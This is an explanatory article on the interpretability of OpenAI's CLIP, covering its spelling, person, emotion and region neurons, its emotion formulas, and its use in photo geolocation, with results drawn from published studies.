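An older set of embeddings, learned from text alone, puts "France" next to other countries: Austria, Belgium and Germany. CLIP's neighbours are things that might appear in the same picture or caption, mixed with words that only look similar. "Pairs" is presumably there because it is "Paris" with two letters swapped, and "Lightbox" because it ends in "box", like "xbox".

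Embeddings learned from text are also known for word arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Goh and colleagues found that this sometimes works with words rendered as images if one first removes the neurons that track spelling, but they give no success rate. Even a success can be weak evidence, since "queen" may already be close to "king" before any arithmetic. Gjølbye and colleagues found this problem with countries and capitals in the DINOv3 models. The step from country to capital had a consistent direction, but adding it to the country located the capital no more often than searching near the country did.

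Gjølbye and colleagues give a better idea of how spelling and meaning compare. They wrote 1,561 words, names and made-up words on 96 photographs in various fonts. They took the embedding of each resulting image and subtracted that of the same photograph with the letters scrambled into a meaningless texture. They then averaged the results for each word and subtracted the average over the vocabulary. They checked whether a word's ten nearest neighbours included its synonym, a word that differs by one letter or, for a country, its capital. For "torch", the synonym was "flashlight" and the lookalike was "touch".

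| Model | Capital | Synonym | One letter different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained vision transformer | 2% | 1% | 33% |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 55% | 20% | 85% |
| DINOv3-7B, trained without captions | 60% | 10% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, a text encoder given typed words | 97% | 74% | 24% |

The untrained network scores 33% on lookalikes because the images share most of their pixels. CLIP scores far higher in every column, so it has learned something about both spelling and meaning, but much more about spelling. CLIP's three nearest neighbours for "germany" were "berlin", "austria" and "poland", and its nearest for "porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch".

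### Spelling neurons and foreign words

Goh and colleagues found a few neurons in CLIP's last convolutional layer that respond to letters rather than to a subject. One is the "-ing" detector, which responds more strongly the closer a string's spelling is to "-ing". It still responds when the text is rotated or resized, so it isn't matching a fixed pattern of pixels.

Goh and colleagues suspect that these neurons help CLIP represent text it can't fully read, much as a child spells out an unfamiliar word. This could explain why they appear so close to the output even though the network can connect words with subjects. The nonsense strings fit this idea, since the encoder has to represent them and no subject neuron would fit them. Nobody has tested the idea directly, for example by switching these neurons off and repeating the nonsense-string experiment.

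CLIP can also read a little in other languages, although OpenAI filtered its training data to be English. One neuron for positive sentiments responds to images of "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and also to "Congratulations" and the Indonesian "Selamat". Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. The model does recognise Arabic, Chinese and Japanese scripts, which activate neurons for the corresponding parts of the world.

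This difference may exist because more French and Spanish than Chinese got past the filter, or because a model that has already learned the alphabet needs fewer examples to learn a new language. Goh and colleagues find the second explanation more exciting but have no evidence that favours it.

### Whether written and pictured dogs share a representation

The multimodal neurons and the photograph-to-word experiment suggest that CLIP connects a written word with the appearance of what it names. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues used methods from cognitive science and reached a different conclusion in *Language-biased image classification* (2022).

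The study described in *watch ai through cogsci*, a blog post by the Flowers team, started from picture-word interference. People who see a picture of a dog with the word "cat" written across it are slower to name the dog and make more mistakes. The interference is stronger when the word is close in meaning to the picture, so "cat" interferes more than "table". According to the post, the usual explanation is that pictures and words activate the same store of meanings. The meanings of "dog" and "cat" overlap, which makes it harder to select the right answer.

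Lemesle and colleagues wrote words on photographs and had CLIP classify them. Both the words and the answer options could be broad ("animal", "furniture") or specific ("dog", "cat"). CLIP's answers shifted strongly towards the written words, as in the typographic attacks that Goh and colleagues reported, but the effect did not depend on whether the word and picture were related in meaning.

The Flowers team then used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares the activations for every pair of images in a set. If CLIP represented written and pictured dogs in the same way, the two should have similar activations. The activations were not similar, and the team concludes that CLIP has no common representation of language and vision.

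The first result is weaker evidence for this than the second. A photograph of a dog already matches the caption "cat" better than "table", which gives "cat" a small advantage as the written word. But if the writing dominates the score, that advantage would hardly change how often the answer switches, whether or not CLIP stores written and visual meanings together.

The similarity analysis is harder to dismiss, but it is a stricter test than matching photographs to words. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.42 with the rendered word "dog", 0.40 with "cat" and 0.37 with "car", but 0.70 with a photograph of a cat. Materzyńska and colleagues' test compares only the three words, so it correctly matches the photograph to "dog". An analysis of all the pairs would group photographs with photographs and words with words, because similarity depends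 mostly on what an image looks like. In that case both findings are correct. CLIP's image encoder represents some meaning shared by photographs and words, but this affects similarity much less than the other differences between them. A few multimodal neurons among thousands of others could produce this pattern.

*Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders* (Vennam et al., 2024) also supports the idea of a small shared part. It reports evidence for a subspace (a limited set of directions within the embedding) that represents what rendered text means regardless of the font.

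The connection also appears very late in the network. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) studied an open CLIP-style vision transformer with about a billion parameters. At every layer, they trained a simple classifier to recognise objects in photographs and tested it on images of the objects' written names, then did the reverse. Recognition of photographs began to improve steeply about 40% of the way through the network, and recognition of written names at about 60%. A classifier trained on one kind of image worked poorly on the other until the last tenth of the network.

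Karki and colleagues also compared photographs with the right word and a lookalike, such as "horse" and "house" for a photograph of a horse. The two words were about equally similar to the photograph in the early and middle layers, and the right word became more similar only in the deepest layers. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, used synonyms and lookalikes in a similar way and found clear differences in meaning only in the final block. They conclude, more sceptically, that vision-language models build their representations of text mainly from its visual texture. The horse–house results are consistent with this conclusion for most of the network's depth.

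## Person, brand and emotion neurons and how CLIP combines them

Goh and colleagues surveyed the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNets and found neurons for particular people, brands and emotions. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people and many of the feelings it can recognise, and represents them by combining neurons. The team worked out some of these combinations for emotions.

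### The Donald Trump neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. The neuron responds strongly to photographs of him in many settings and to caricatures and effigies. It also responds to his political symbols and slogans, such as "Make America Great Again" hats and "The Wall".

To study the neuron's full range, the team made a conditional probability plot from about 650 hand-labelled images. Activations have no natural unit, so the team measured them in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Activations can be this high because the neuron is close to zero for most images and extremely active for a few. In a bell-shaped distribution, practically no images would lie that far out.

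The team searched Google Images for eleven people "giving a speech at a microphone", discarded pictures without a clear view of the face, and compared the neuron's median activation for each person. Because the search phrase was the same for everyone, a podium or microphone is unlikely to explain the differences. Pictures of Trump activated the neuron most strongly, while pictures of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and his adviser Steve Bannon, activated it more weakly. In general, the activations matched the researchers' informal sense of how closely each person is associated with Trump.

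The most negative values came from images of musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, video games such as Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team also tested the top ten Google Images results for "black rights" and for "gay rights", which they chose without looking at the activations first. These images reliably gave values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols had the strongest effect, with rainbow flags and photographs of King at least 4 standard deviations below zero, compared with 2.5 for a picture of black teenagers raising their fists.

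These negative values occur before the ReLU, which sets them to zero, so they never reach the embedding. A rainbow flag therefore has the same effect through this neuron as any other picture that leaves it inactive. The negative values do show what the earlier layers have learned to treat as evidence that an image isn't about Trump.

### Who gets a neuron

Pictures of politicians and celebrities speaking are among the most popular on the internet, and it is hard to caption them without knowing who is talking. Goh and colleagues think this is why CLIP devotes so much capacity to public figures. Which people get a neuron is partly random, but also seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019. The team suspects that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron, but nobody has tested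 this by training a model.

CLIP also has a Jesus neuron, which responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. Its Hitler neuron responds to Hitler's face, Nazi symbols and historical documents, but also to German food, so its associations can be quite loose.

CLIP represents people who have no neuron of their own through several related neurons. For example, Pence weakly activates the Trump neuron, and this is part of how CLIP represents him. The team found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. Many other pictures also activate these two neurons, so each can identify the person only in combination with other neurons. RN50x4 has 2,560 neurons in its last block, too few for every person to have one, but they form almost 3.3 million pairs. Even if most pairs are useless, the rest could represent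 a great many people, including some who aren't famous.

This makes the dedicated neurons harder to explain. In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) say it is unsurprising that CLIP has high-level features, since it needs them to match pictures with captions. They find it more surprising that some of these features sit in a single neuron, and note that the 2021 paper only implies why. Combinations may cause occasional mix-ups, which hurt the model's performance more when the person appears in many training batches. That would fit the case of Trump, but it is a guess.

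### Brands and fictional universes

Brand neurons respond to a company or product much as person neurons respond to a person. Goh and colleagues give Lego, Disney, Pokémon and Minecraft as examples. They also describe neurons for fictional universes, which respond to the characters and concepts of an invented world such as *Star Wars*. The researchers sorted neurons into these families by hand, and the families overlap. Pokémon and *Star Wars* are each both a brand and a fictional world, and the Spider-Man neuron responds to a cast of heroes and villains.

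A brand's appearance is harder to separate from its written name than a person's is. A photograph of Trump's face contains no text, but a photograph of a Lego set usually includes the word "Lego", and many logos are the company's name in a special typeface. A neuron that responded only to the written name would therefore also respond to many photographs of the products. Ruling this out would require testing images of products with the name removed. There is also less evidence for the brand neurons than for the Trump neuron. Goh and colleagues hand-labelled images across the activation range only for the Trump neuron, a mental illness neuron and a regional neuron. They described the brand neurons from feature visualizations, rendered words and the images that activated them most.

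### Emotion neurons

A slight change in someone's expression can change a picture's meaning and therefore its caption. Goh and colleagues found dozens of neurons for different emotions. Most respond to posture, animals' expressions, drawings and written words as well as to faces. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the word "joy". The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and "WTF", and to surprised people even when something hides most of the face. The team defines emotion neurons broadly enough to include a "creative" neuron, which responds to art studios.

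A few emotion neurons are narrower, such as the "silly expression" neuron, which responds most to peace signs and to duckface, the exaggerated pout that people make in selfies. Other neurons respond mainly to something else but also help to represent emotions. For example, a neuron that mainly responds to prisons helps to represent "persecuted", and one that responds most strongly to question marks helps to represent "curious".

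The names of these neurons can be misleading. A happiness neuron responds to signs of happiness, such as smiles, but people smile for many reasons. Goh and colleagues cite a 2019 review by psychologists on the difficulty of inferring emotion from facial movements. Written words are an even poorer guide, because a poster that says "joy" isn't evidence of how the person standing next to it feels. The neuron can also respond in error, for example to a grimace that looks like a smile.

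Researchers have found similar features with other methods. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a "smile" feature whose strongest examples include both images and captions. CLIP's text encoder processed the captions as text, so this feature links the two encoders, whereas the neurons in the 2021 paper link photographs to words inside images.

Later researchers have also used a score, rather than judgement, to decide what counts as an emotion neuron. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026), which studies newer models that process speech and images, measures how often each neuron is active for each emotion. The score is the gap between the highest and second-highest of these rates. If a neuron were active for 60% of happy faces, 45% of surprised ones and fewer of the rest, it would score 15 percentage points for happiness. The top 0.5% of neurons for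 each emotion count as emotion-sensitive, and random sets of the same size serve as a control. This method is more objective than looking at pictures, but it gives a score of zero to a neuron that responds equally to two emotions, and such shared neurons are important in CLIP.

### The mental illness neuron

One neuron, which Goh and colleagues call the mental illness neuron, responds to a broad range of negative mental states. It responds most strongly to images of words, including "depression", "anxiety" and "lonely", clinical terms such as "therapy" and "disorder", and insults such as "psycho". It responds more weakly to pictures of drugs, faces that look sad or stressed, and the names of negative emotions.

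The team also labelled images across this neuron's range of activations. The images that activated it most strongly all belonged to categories of negative mental states. Images of exercise, sport and music events inhibited it the most, and pictures of pets and travel often produced negative activations.

The neuron responds to both ordinary sadness and clinical illness. This may reflect how people write captions, since someone can post that they are "depressed" about the weather without meaning that they have the illness. A high activation is therefore not evidence that the person in a picture is ill. Many people with depression go running, so the neuron's inhibition by sport shows only that pictures of sport rarely appear with this vocabulary online.

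### Classifying ImageNet with three neurons per class

To see how neurons work together, Goh and colleagues began with the simplest case they could find, a sparse linear classifier for ImageNet. It computes a score for each class by multiplying every neuron's activation by a weight and adding the results. Training sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The version they examined uses only about three neurons per class, so about 3,000 of its roughly 2.56 million weights are nonzero, few enough for a person to read through.

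The correct class was among the classifier's five highest-scoring answers for 56.4% of images. That is poor for ImageNet, but guessing would give 0.5%.

Many ImageNet classes share neurons. A bird neuron counts as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and a string instrument neuron counts as evidence for violins, cellos and banjos. These shared neurons group classes roughly as WordNet does, the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes, in which a Labrador is a dog and a dog is a mammal. CLIP was not trained on this hierarchy, and its neurons also form groups that WordNet lacks, such as one for classes connected with water.

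The sharing helps explain both results. A dog neuron narrows a thousand classes down to the dogs, but it can't separate a husky from a border collie. With only a couple of other neurons to tell breeds apart, the classifier will often pick a dog of the wrong breed. Goh and colleagues suggest that such hierarchies may be universal in learning systems. One model trained on human captions is weak evidence for that, because the captions already contain words like "bird" and "dog".

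Later researchers have built more complex classifiers that also rely on a few concepts. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extract features from a trained network with a sparse autoencoder, have GPT-4.1 name them and label example images, and then train a new layer to detect these concepts. A sparse linear classifier predicts the class from the concepts. On several data sets, the method was more accurate than earlier concept bottleneck models that used equally few concepts.

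De Santis and colleagues also warn that accuracy does not prove the names are right. When a classifier can draw on many concepts, their values can carry hidden information about the classes. In earlier work they cite, replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy. Restricting each decision to a few concepts reduces this problem, so the three-neuron classifier is better evidence for its neurons' names than a more accurate one with hundreds of neurons per class would be.

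CLIP itself can also be trained to use only a few hundred active features per image, with little loss of zero-shot accuracy. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) lengthened the embedding to 55,296 numbers and added a ReLU at the end, so that none of the numbers can be negative. Otherwise they trained the model almost as usual. For a typical input, only 0.66% of the numbers, or about 365, were active. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 77.1%, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary model with the same training data, and the average over six such tests was slightly higher (75.6% versus 75.1%). The sparse model was worse at matching captions to pictures with several subjects.

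### How a caption sets the weights

In zero-shot classification, there is no training stage to find the weights. The caption supplies them, as the approximate formula from the caption search shows. With $x$ again for the neuron activations and $t$ for the caption's embedding, the score, called the logit, is

$$\text{logit}\approx\frac{x^{\top}W\,t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}=\frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}\sum_{k}x_k\,(Wt)_k$$

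The form is called bilinear because the numerator is linear in each of $x$ and $t$ when the other is fixed.

The matrix $W$ comes from the attention layer that produces the embedding. In each head $h$, the attention weights $\alpha_{h,p}$ over the grid positions $p$ add up to 1. If every position had the same activations $x$, the embedding $y=\sum_h\sum_p\alpha_{h,p}\,x_pV_h$ would therefore simplify to $x\sum_h V_h$, so $W$ is the sum of the heads' matrices $V_h$, leaving aside some constant terms. In real images the activations vary between positions, so using $xW$ for the embedding is only an approximation.

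For a fixed caption, $Wt$ is a list with one weight for each neuron. Activity in a neuron with a positive weight raises the caption's score, and activity in one with a negative weight lowers it. The ImageNet classifier has the same kind of list for each class, but CLIP can produce one for any sentence. OpenAI describes the result as a "simple algebra" of concepts.

### Jealousy as success plus grumpiness

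English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. To find out how CLIP deals with the others, Goh and colleagues took a list of emotion words from a "feeling wheel", a chart that therapists use, and put each word into three sentences, such as "i am feeling {emotion}". They computed $Wt$ for every sentence and then trained a sparse classifier to tell the emotions apart from these lists of weights. The few neurons that it relied on for a word became that word's formula:

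- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- interested = question mark + heart
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

The following table illustrates the first two formulas with invented numbers. Every weight is 1, and the division by the lengths is left out.

| Picture | Success | Grumpy | Relaxed | Score for "jealous" | Score for "bored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
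| Someone scowling at a rival's trophy | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Someone slumped on a sofa with a sour face | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A beaming winner | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The grumpy neuron is equally active in the first two pictures, so the other neurons determine whether "jealous" or "bored" scores higher. The third picture shows a weakness of adding the neurons' contributions together. The winner isn't grumpy at all, but "jealous" scores as high as it does for the scowling rival. CLIP would label the picture correctly only if another caption, such as "proud", scored higher.

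Some formulas include neurons for objects or periods of time, such as a lightning neuron in "powerful" and a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 in "embarrassed". The mental illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", and the team thinks it helps separate healthy from unhealthy versions of an emotion. Other formulas rely on offensive associations. For example, "pressured" draws on a neuron for Asian culture. Inoffensive formulas can also be crude. Goh and colleagues note that subtracting sickness from intimacy excludes intimate moments with a loved one who is ill.

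The formulas are also simpler than what the model computes. The classifier kept the neurons that best distinguish one emotion word from the others, so it would omit a neuron that contributes equally to all of them. The team then removed by hand the neurons that respond to pairs of letters or words, and chose which formulas to show. "Jealous = success + grumpy" summarizes the main differences between "jealous" and other emotion words, but leaves out much of what contributes to the score.

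### Testing the formulas

The team checked every formula they show with the blank-image test described earlier. Each time, raising the activation of the neuron with the largest weight increased the score for the emotion word.

This confirms the direction of the effect for the most important neuron, but not for the others or for the sum. A blank image is also an easy case, because the bilinear formula works best when activations are nearly the same at every position, as they are here. A harder test would use photographs of people and compare the predicted changes in score with the actual ones.

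Some evidence supports a similar algebra in vision transformers. Gandelsman and colleagues studied how late neurons in a CLIP transformer affect the embedding through later attention layers. They found that each neuron pushes the embedding in roughly the same direction every time, by varying amounts. This consistency is needed to treat a neuron's effect as a single term in a sum. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, so only a small share of the neurons would matter for any one image.

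### Pleasantness and intensity

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). Goh and colleagues looked for a similar structure in CLIP by arranging the neuron weights for all the emotion words in a table and applying non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates a large table by combining a few patterns without negative amounts.

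Two patterns corresponded roughly to valence and arousal. Seven came close to a standard list of basic emotion categories: happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry. The exception was "disgusted", which was replaced by a group related to affection that included "loving" and "valued" but also "lonely" and "insignificant".

The resemblance may come more from CLIP's text encoder than from how its neurons respond to pictures. The weights $Wt$ are a fixed linear function of the caption's embedding, so captions with similar embeddings get similar weights. For example, if the text encoder places "furious" near "angry", their neuron weights will be close too, whatever the neurons respond to.

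Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, avoid this problem by using only the image encoder. They collected 1,544 photographs of rooms, streets and other built spaces, without people or text. Japanese adults rated the pictures for valence or arousal, giving each picture about 120 ratings of each kind. The researchers then used a linear formula to predict each picture's average ratings from its embedding. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that the formula explained for new pictures.

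| Image encoder | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86.5% | 80.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled images | 77.6% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.7% | 67.9% |

CLIP's image embeddings contain both valence and arousal in a simple form. Captions may be part of the reason, since they often mention whether a place is cosy or bleak, but CLIP also learned from different and more varied pictures. Its advantage was less consistent for arousal. When Yonekura and colleagues instead estimated a picture's rating from its five nearest neighbours, CLIP did better than the other vision transformer on valence but no better on arousal.

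The same difference appears in newer models that combine an image encoder with a language model. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, studied three of them. For each of six emotions, they averaged a model's activations over many examples and subtracted the average over all six to get a direction for that emotion. They did this separately for written stories, photographs of faces, and generated portraits and scenes. The main difference among the six directions matched human ratings of valence fairly well for all these sources, but the match with arousal varied.

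In a stronger version of the blank-image test, Xing and colleagues added an emotion's direction to the activations while the model processed photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, this multiplied the probability of the matching emotion word by about 140 on average and cut the probabilities of the other five to about a quarter. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Directions from written stories worked about as well as those from faces, although the two were not very similar (cosine similarity between 0.15 and 0.31). The intervention was large, at half the average length of the layer's activations, but its effect was specific. On a second set of faces, it changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the pictures and the predicted gender for 2%.

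## Region neurons and locating photographs

The right caption for a picture often depends on where the picture comes from. For example, blizzards come up more in discussions of Canada, and Vegemite in discussions of Australia. Goh and colleagues found "region neurons" in CLIP, which respond to particular parts of the world. CLIP can also guess a photograph's location, a task called geolocation, and researchers have built specialised systems on this ability. No known study shows that region neurons cause the ability, though they seem an obvious explanation.

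### What activates a region neuron

A region neuron responds to the names of countries and cities in its region and to the local architecture, clothing, wildlife and public figures. It also responds to faces of the region's most common ethnic group and to the local script, if that isn't the Roman alphabet.

When Goh and colleagues showed the encoder an unlabeled world map, the region neurons responded to the matching part of the map. The responses seemed strongest around distinctive coastlines, such as the Gulf of Carpentaria in Australia and the Gulf of Guinea in Africa. Neurons for small places, such as New York, may not respond to a world map at all, so this test can miss them.

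The map test can also pick up neurons that are mainly about something else, which Goh and colleagues call "secondarily regional". An entrepreneurship neuron responds weakly to California and a cold neuron to the Arctic. An "angel" neuron also responds to California, presumably because of Los Angeles. Some links are offensive: an immigration neuron responds to Latin America and a terrorism neuron to the Middle East. Because a weak response to one map could be an accident, Goh and colleagues recommend checking that a neuron responds to the same region on several maps and to the names of countries or cities there.

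### Neurons for large and small regions

Region neurons respond to areas as large as a hemisphere and as small as part of a country, such as the West Coast of the United States. A Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to bears, moose, coniferous forests and the top third of a world map.

A picture of Los Angeles often doesn't activate the West Coast, United States and Northern Hemisphere neurons together. The Europe neuron does respond to the names of European cities, but the general United States neuron usually stays inactive when a narrower one, such as the West Coast neuron, covers the place. An inactive United States neuron is therefore weak evidence that a picture isn't American. To recognise American pictures in general, CLIP would have to combine the general neuron with the narrower ones.

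CLIP models differ in which regions have their own neuron, and the amount of training data about a region doesn't fully explain whether it has one. Every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined has an Australia neuron, but some have no United Kingdom neuron and seem to represent the country with a Europe neuron. The team guesses that Australia gets its own neuron because it is both a country and a continent, so it has no obvious larger group to belong to.

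### How many region neurons there are

To estimate the number of region neurons, Goh and colleagues checked the five rendered words that most activated each neuron against a list of geographic words, which included place names, related adjectives, currencies and names for inhabitants. In RN50x4, all five words were geographic for 64 of the 2,560 neurons (2.5%). In other CLIP models, the share was between 2% and 4%.

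This count is too strict, because some words suggest a region without naming it. For example, "volkswagen" ranks high for a Germany neuron and "palm" for a neuron that responds to the equatorial regions. The team grouped the neurons by how many of their top five words were geographic and estimated what share of each group was regional. A fairly conservative definition of a region neuron gave about 4% of all neurons, or roughly 100 in RN50x4, while a looser one could give as much as 8%. The difference depends mostly on definitional choices such as whether to include polysemantic neurons with only one regional meaning.

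### The Africa neurons

RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. Goh and colleagues had feared that a model trained on English text would represent Africa in even less detail, but CLIP still represents many Western countries in much more detail. The researchers estimate that about 4% of the region neurons are for Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. CLIP may still represent individual African countries through combinations of neurons.

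The neurons also reflect things the researchers didn't know. An early feature visualization for the South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which turned out to be the title of a South African television drama. The team suspected that the three neurons differ in more than the country names and flags they respond to, but felt they lacked the cultural knowledge to say how.

Goh and colleagues studied one of the three neurons in detail by hand-labelling more than 400 images from across its range of activations. They call it the East Africa neuron, but the label is doubtful because the word it responds to most strongly is "Ghana", which is in West Africa. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national signs, including maps, web domains, mobile phone companies and television networks. Medium activations were mostly related to ethnicity and came from pictures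 of people of African descent. They had not seen such a clear change between medium and strong activations in the other neurons they studied closely.

Their explanation is that any picture of a person gives weak evidence about ethnicity and therefore about region, while a flag is rare but gives strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face adds 5 to the neuron's activation and a flag adds 20. If a collection has 10,000 pictures with such a face and 100 with such a flag, nearly all the pictures with activations near 5 will show faces, and those at 20 or above will all show flags.

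Medium activations are much more common than strong ones, so this neuron usually responds to someone's appearance. A portrait of a Black woman in London could presumably activate it too, so a medium activation is a much less reliable sign of where a photograph was taken than a strong one.

Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is negative for symbols of other countries, such as the British flag, and for people who are not of African descent. Many of the most negative values come from military vehicles and handguns. Goh and colleagues note that Ghana is more peaceful than most African countries and wonder whether the neuron learned this, but did not test it.

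### How well CLIP locates photographs

OpenAI noticed during development that CLIP could recognise many places. To measure this, Radford and colleagues built Country211, a test with 21,100 photographs from 211 countries. In zero-shot classification, the CLIP model RN50x4 named the right country for 20.2% of the photographs, and the larger ViT-L/14 did so for 32.7%. Random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time. A linear classifier trained on ViT-L/14's image features reached 42.9%.

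CLIP has also been tested on IM2GPS, an older set of photographs with known coordinates. The guess for each photograph was the location of its closest match, by embedding, among a million reference photographs. This placed 32.9% of the photographs within 25 km of the right spot, compared with 43.0% for the best specialised system in the comparison.

The region neurons could well contribute to these results. In the approximate formula for CLIP's score, a caption gives each neuron a weight, so a caption that mentions Kenya might give a large weight to an Africa neuron. A direct test would be to switch off the region neurons and compare the loss of accuracy on Country211 with the loss from switching off other equally active neurons. Without such a test, it remains possible that CLIP relies mostly on information spread over many neurons, as it seems to do for San Francisco.

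### Systems built on CLIP

StreetCLIP was the first of three well-known systems. To build it, Haas, Alberti and Skreta (2023, *Learning Generalized Zero-Shot Learners for Open-Domain Image Geolocalization*) trained CLIP further on 1.1 million Street View images. They generated the captions from a template that named the town, region and country. The captions differed only in these names, so the model could match them to the images only by learning what the places look like. Naming the region and country also distinguished towns with the same name.

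StreetCLIP still uses zero-shot classification, so a user can give it candidate places that were not in its training data. On IM2GPS and the larger Im2GPS3k, Haas and colleagues improved on the best earlier results by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points at some distances. The earlier systems had trained on more than four million images.

*GeoCLIP* (2023) matches photographs to coordinates instead of place names. It keeps CLIP's image encoder but replaces the text encoder with a location encoder, which turns a latitude and longitude into an embedding. Training brings each photograph's embedding close to that of its coordinates. To locate a new photograph, the system compares its embedding with those of many candidate coordinates and returns the coordinates with the closest match.

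In 2024, the StreetCLIP team and Chelsea Finn followed with PIGEON, which adds further stages. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, describe it as combining contrastive training, a division of the map into meaningful cells and a final search among similar images to refine the guess.

The table below gives the share of photographs that CLIP and GeoCLIP located within each distance. The GeoCLIP figures for Im2GPS3k come from *Towards Interpretable Geo-localization* (2025). That paper's own concept-based system did slightly better at every distance, locating 34.0% of photographs within 25 km.

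| System | Test set | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a million reference photographs | IM2GPS | 13.9% | 32.9% | 43.0% | 62.0% | 79.3% |
| GeoCLIP | Im2GPS3k | 10.8% | 31.1% | 48.7% | 67.6% | 83.2% |
| GeoCLIP | YFCC26k | 11.6% | 22.2% | 36.7% | 57.5% | 76.0% |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't show whether GeoCLIP was better than CLIP. In these results, the systems usually found the right part of the world but rarely the right neighbourhood.

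### Which clues CLIP uses

Lee and colleagues investigated what a CLIP model uses to tell nearby places apart. They collected 9,085 Street View images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles, including Hollywood, Pasadena and Koreatown, and used an open CLIP-style vision transformer. Zero-shot, the model correctly classified 39.03% of the test images. Training a linear classifier on the unchanged embeddings didn't help (38.52%), but retraining some or all of the image encoder raised accuracy to between 75.94% and 82.10%.

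Zero-shot accuracy fell only to 36.24% when the team replaced the place names in the captions with descriptions of each area's buildings, plants and streets. It fell to 11.15% when they assigned the descriptions to the wrong areas.

To see which clues mattered, the researchers erased one kind of object at a time and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. In one of the retrained models, erasing vegetation changed 7.92% of the answers, erasing the sky changed 5.65%, and erasing text or vehicles changed less than 2%. The small effect of text is surprising because the model recognizes text so well, but street signs may be too small or too rare in these images to help much. Trees and sky also tend to cover more of an image, so the figures don't rank the clues fairly. The researchers compared each removal with erasing a random area of the same size, but they still warn against treating the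 results as a measure of each clue's causal importance.

They also cut the images into small squares and shuffled them. With the smallest squares, this changed 43% to 46% of the retrained models' answers, compared with 11% to 15% when the encoder was unchanged. The retrained models seem to depend more on how a scene is arranged. But shuffling also damages ordinary object recognition, so the effect may not be specific to geography.

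More than half of the test images (55.39%) came from the same coordinates as a training image, with the camera pointing in another direction. The retrained models may have achieved their high accuracy by memorising particular street corners instead of learning what Hollywood looks like in general.

CLIP's unchanged embeddings are more useful at the level of countries. For *GeoSEAN*, Syukron, Ekaputra and Widhianingsih (2026) collected 4,850 pictures from the eleven countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Zero-shot classification with CLIP's ViT-L/14 was right for 62.45% of the test pictures. A small neural network trained on the unchanged embeddings reached 85.91%. It most often confused countries with similar streets, labelling 11% of the Malaysian pictures as Singapore and 10% of the Cambodian ones as Thailand.

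Countries may differ more than districts of one city. The methods also differ, since the Los Angeles study used only a linear classifier, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger one might perform better on the unchanged embeddings. The ASEAN result may also be too high, because a classifier could partly learn to recognise a picture's source instead of its country. Most pictures of Thailand and Singapore came from a collection in the style of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from Street View. Brunei and Timor-Leste had no pictures from that collection, and most of theirs were street-level images from another source.

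Syukron and colleagues also mapped the encoder's attention. For a picture from Myanmar, the map highlighted the road, a shopfront and the writing on signs. They do not treat the maps as causal evidence, because attention to an object does not show that the object changed the answer. Neither 2026 study examined individual neurons, and both used vision transformers, whereas Goh and colleagues found the region neurons in ResNets.

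### General-purpose models in late 2026

Systems built on CLIP once led in geolocation, but general models that accept images and reason in text now do better on most recent tests. The results depend heavily on the kind of photograph.

In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models on 6,152 street scenes from 123 countries. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right country for 92.4% of them, and its median error was 4.2 km. The team had removed pictures without clear geographic clues, which made the task easier. The same model's median error was 150.4 km on Google Maps users' photographs from the United States, many of which were taken indoors.

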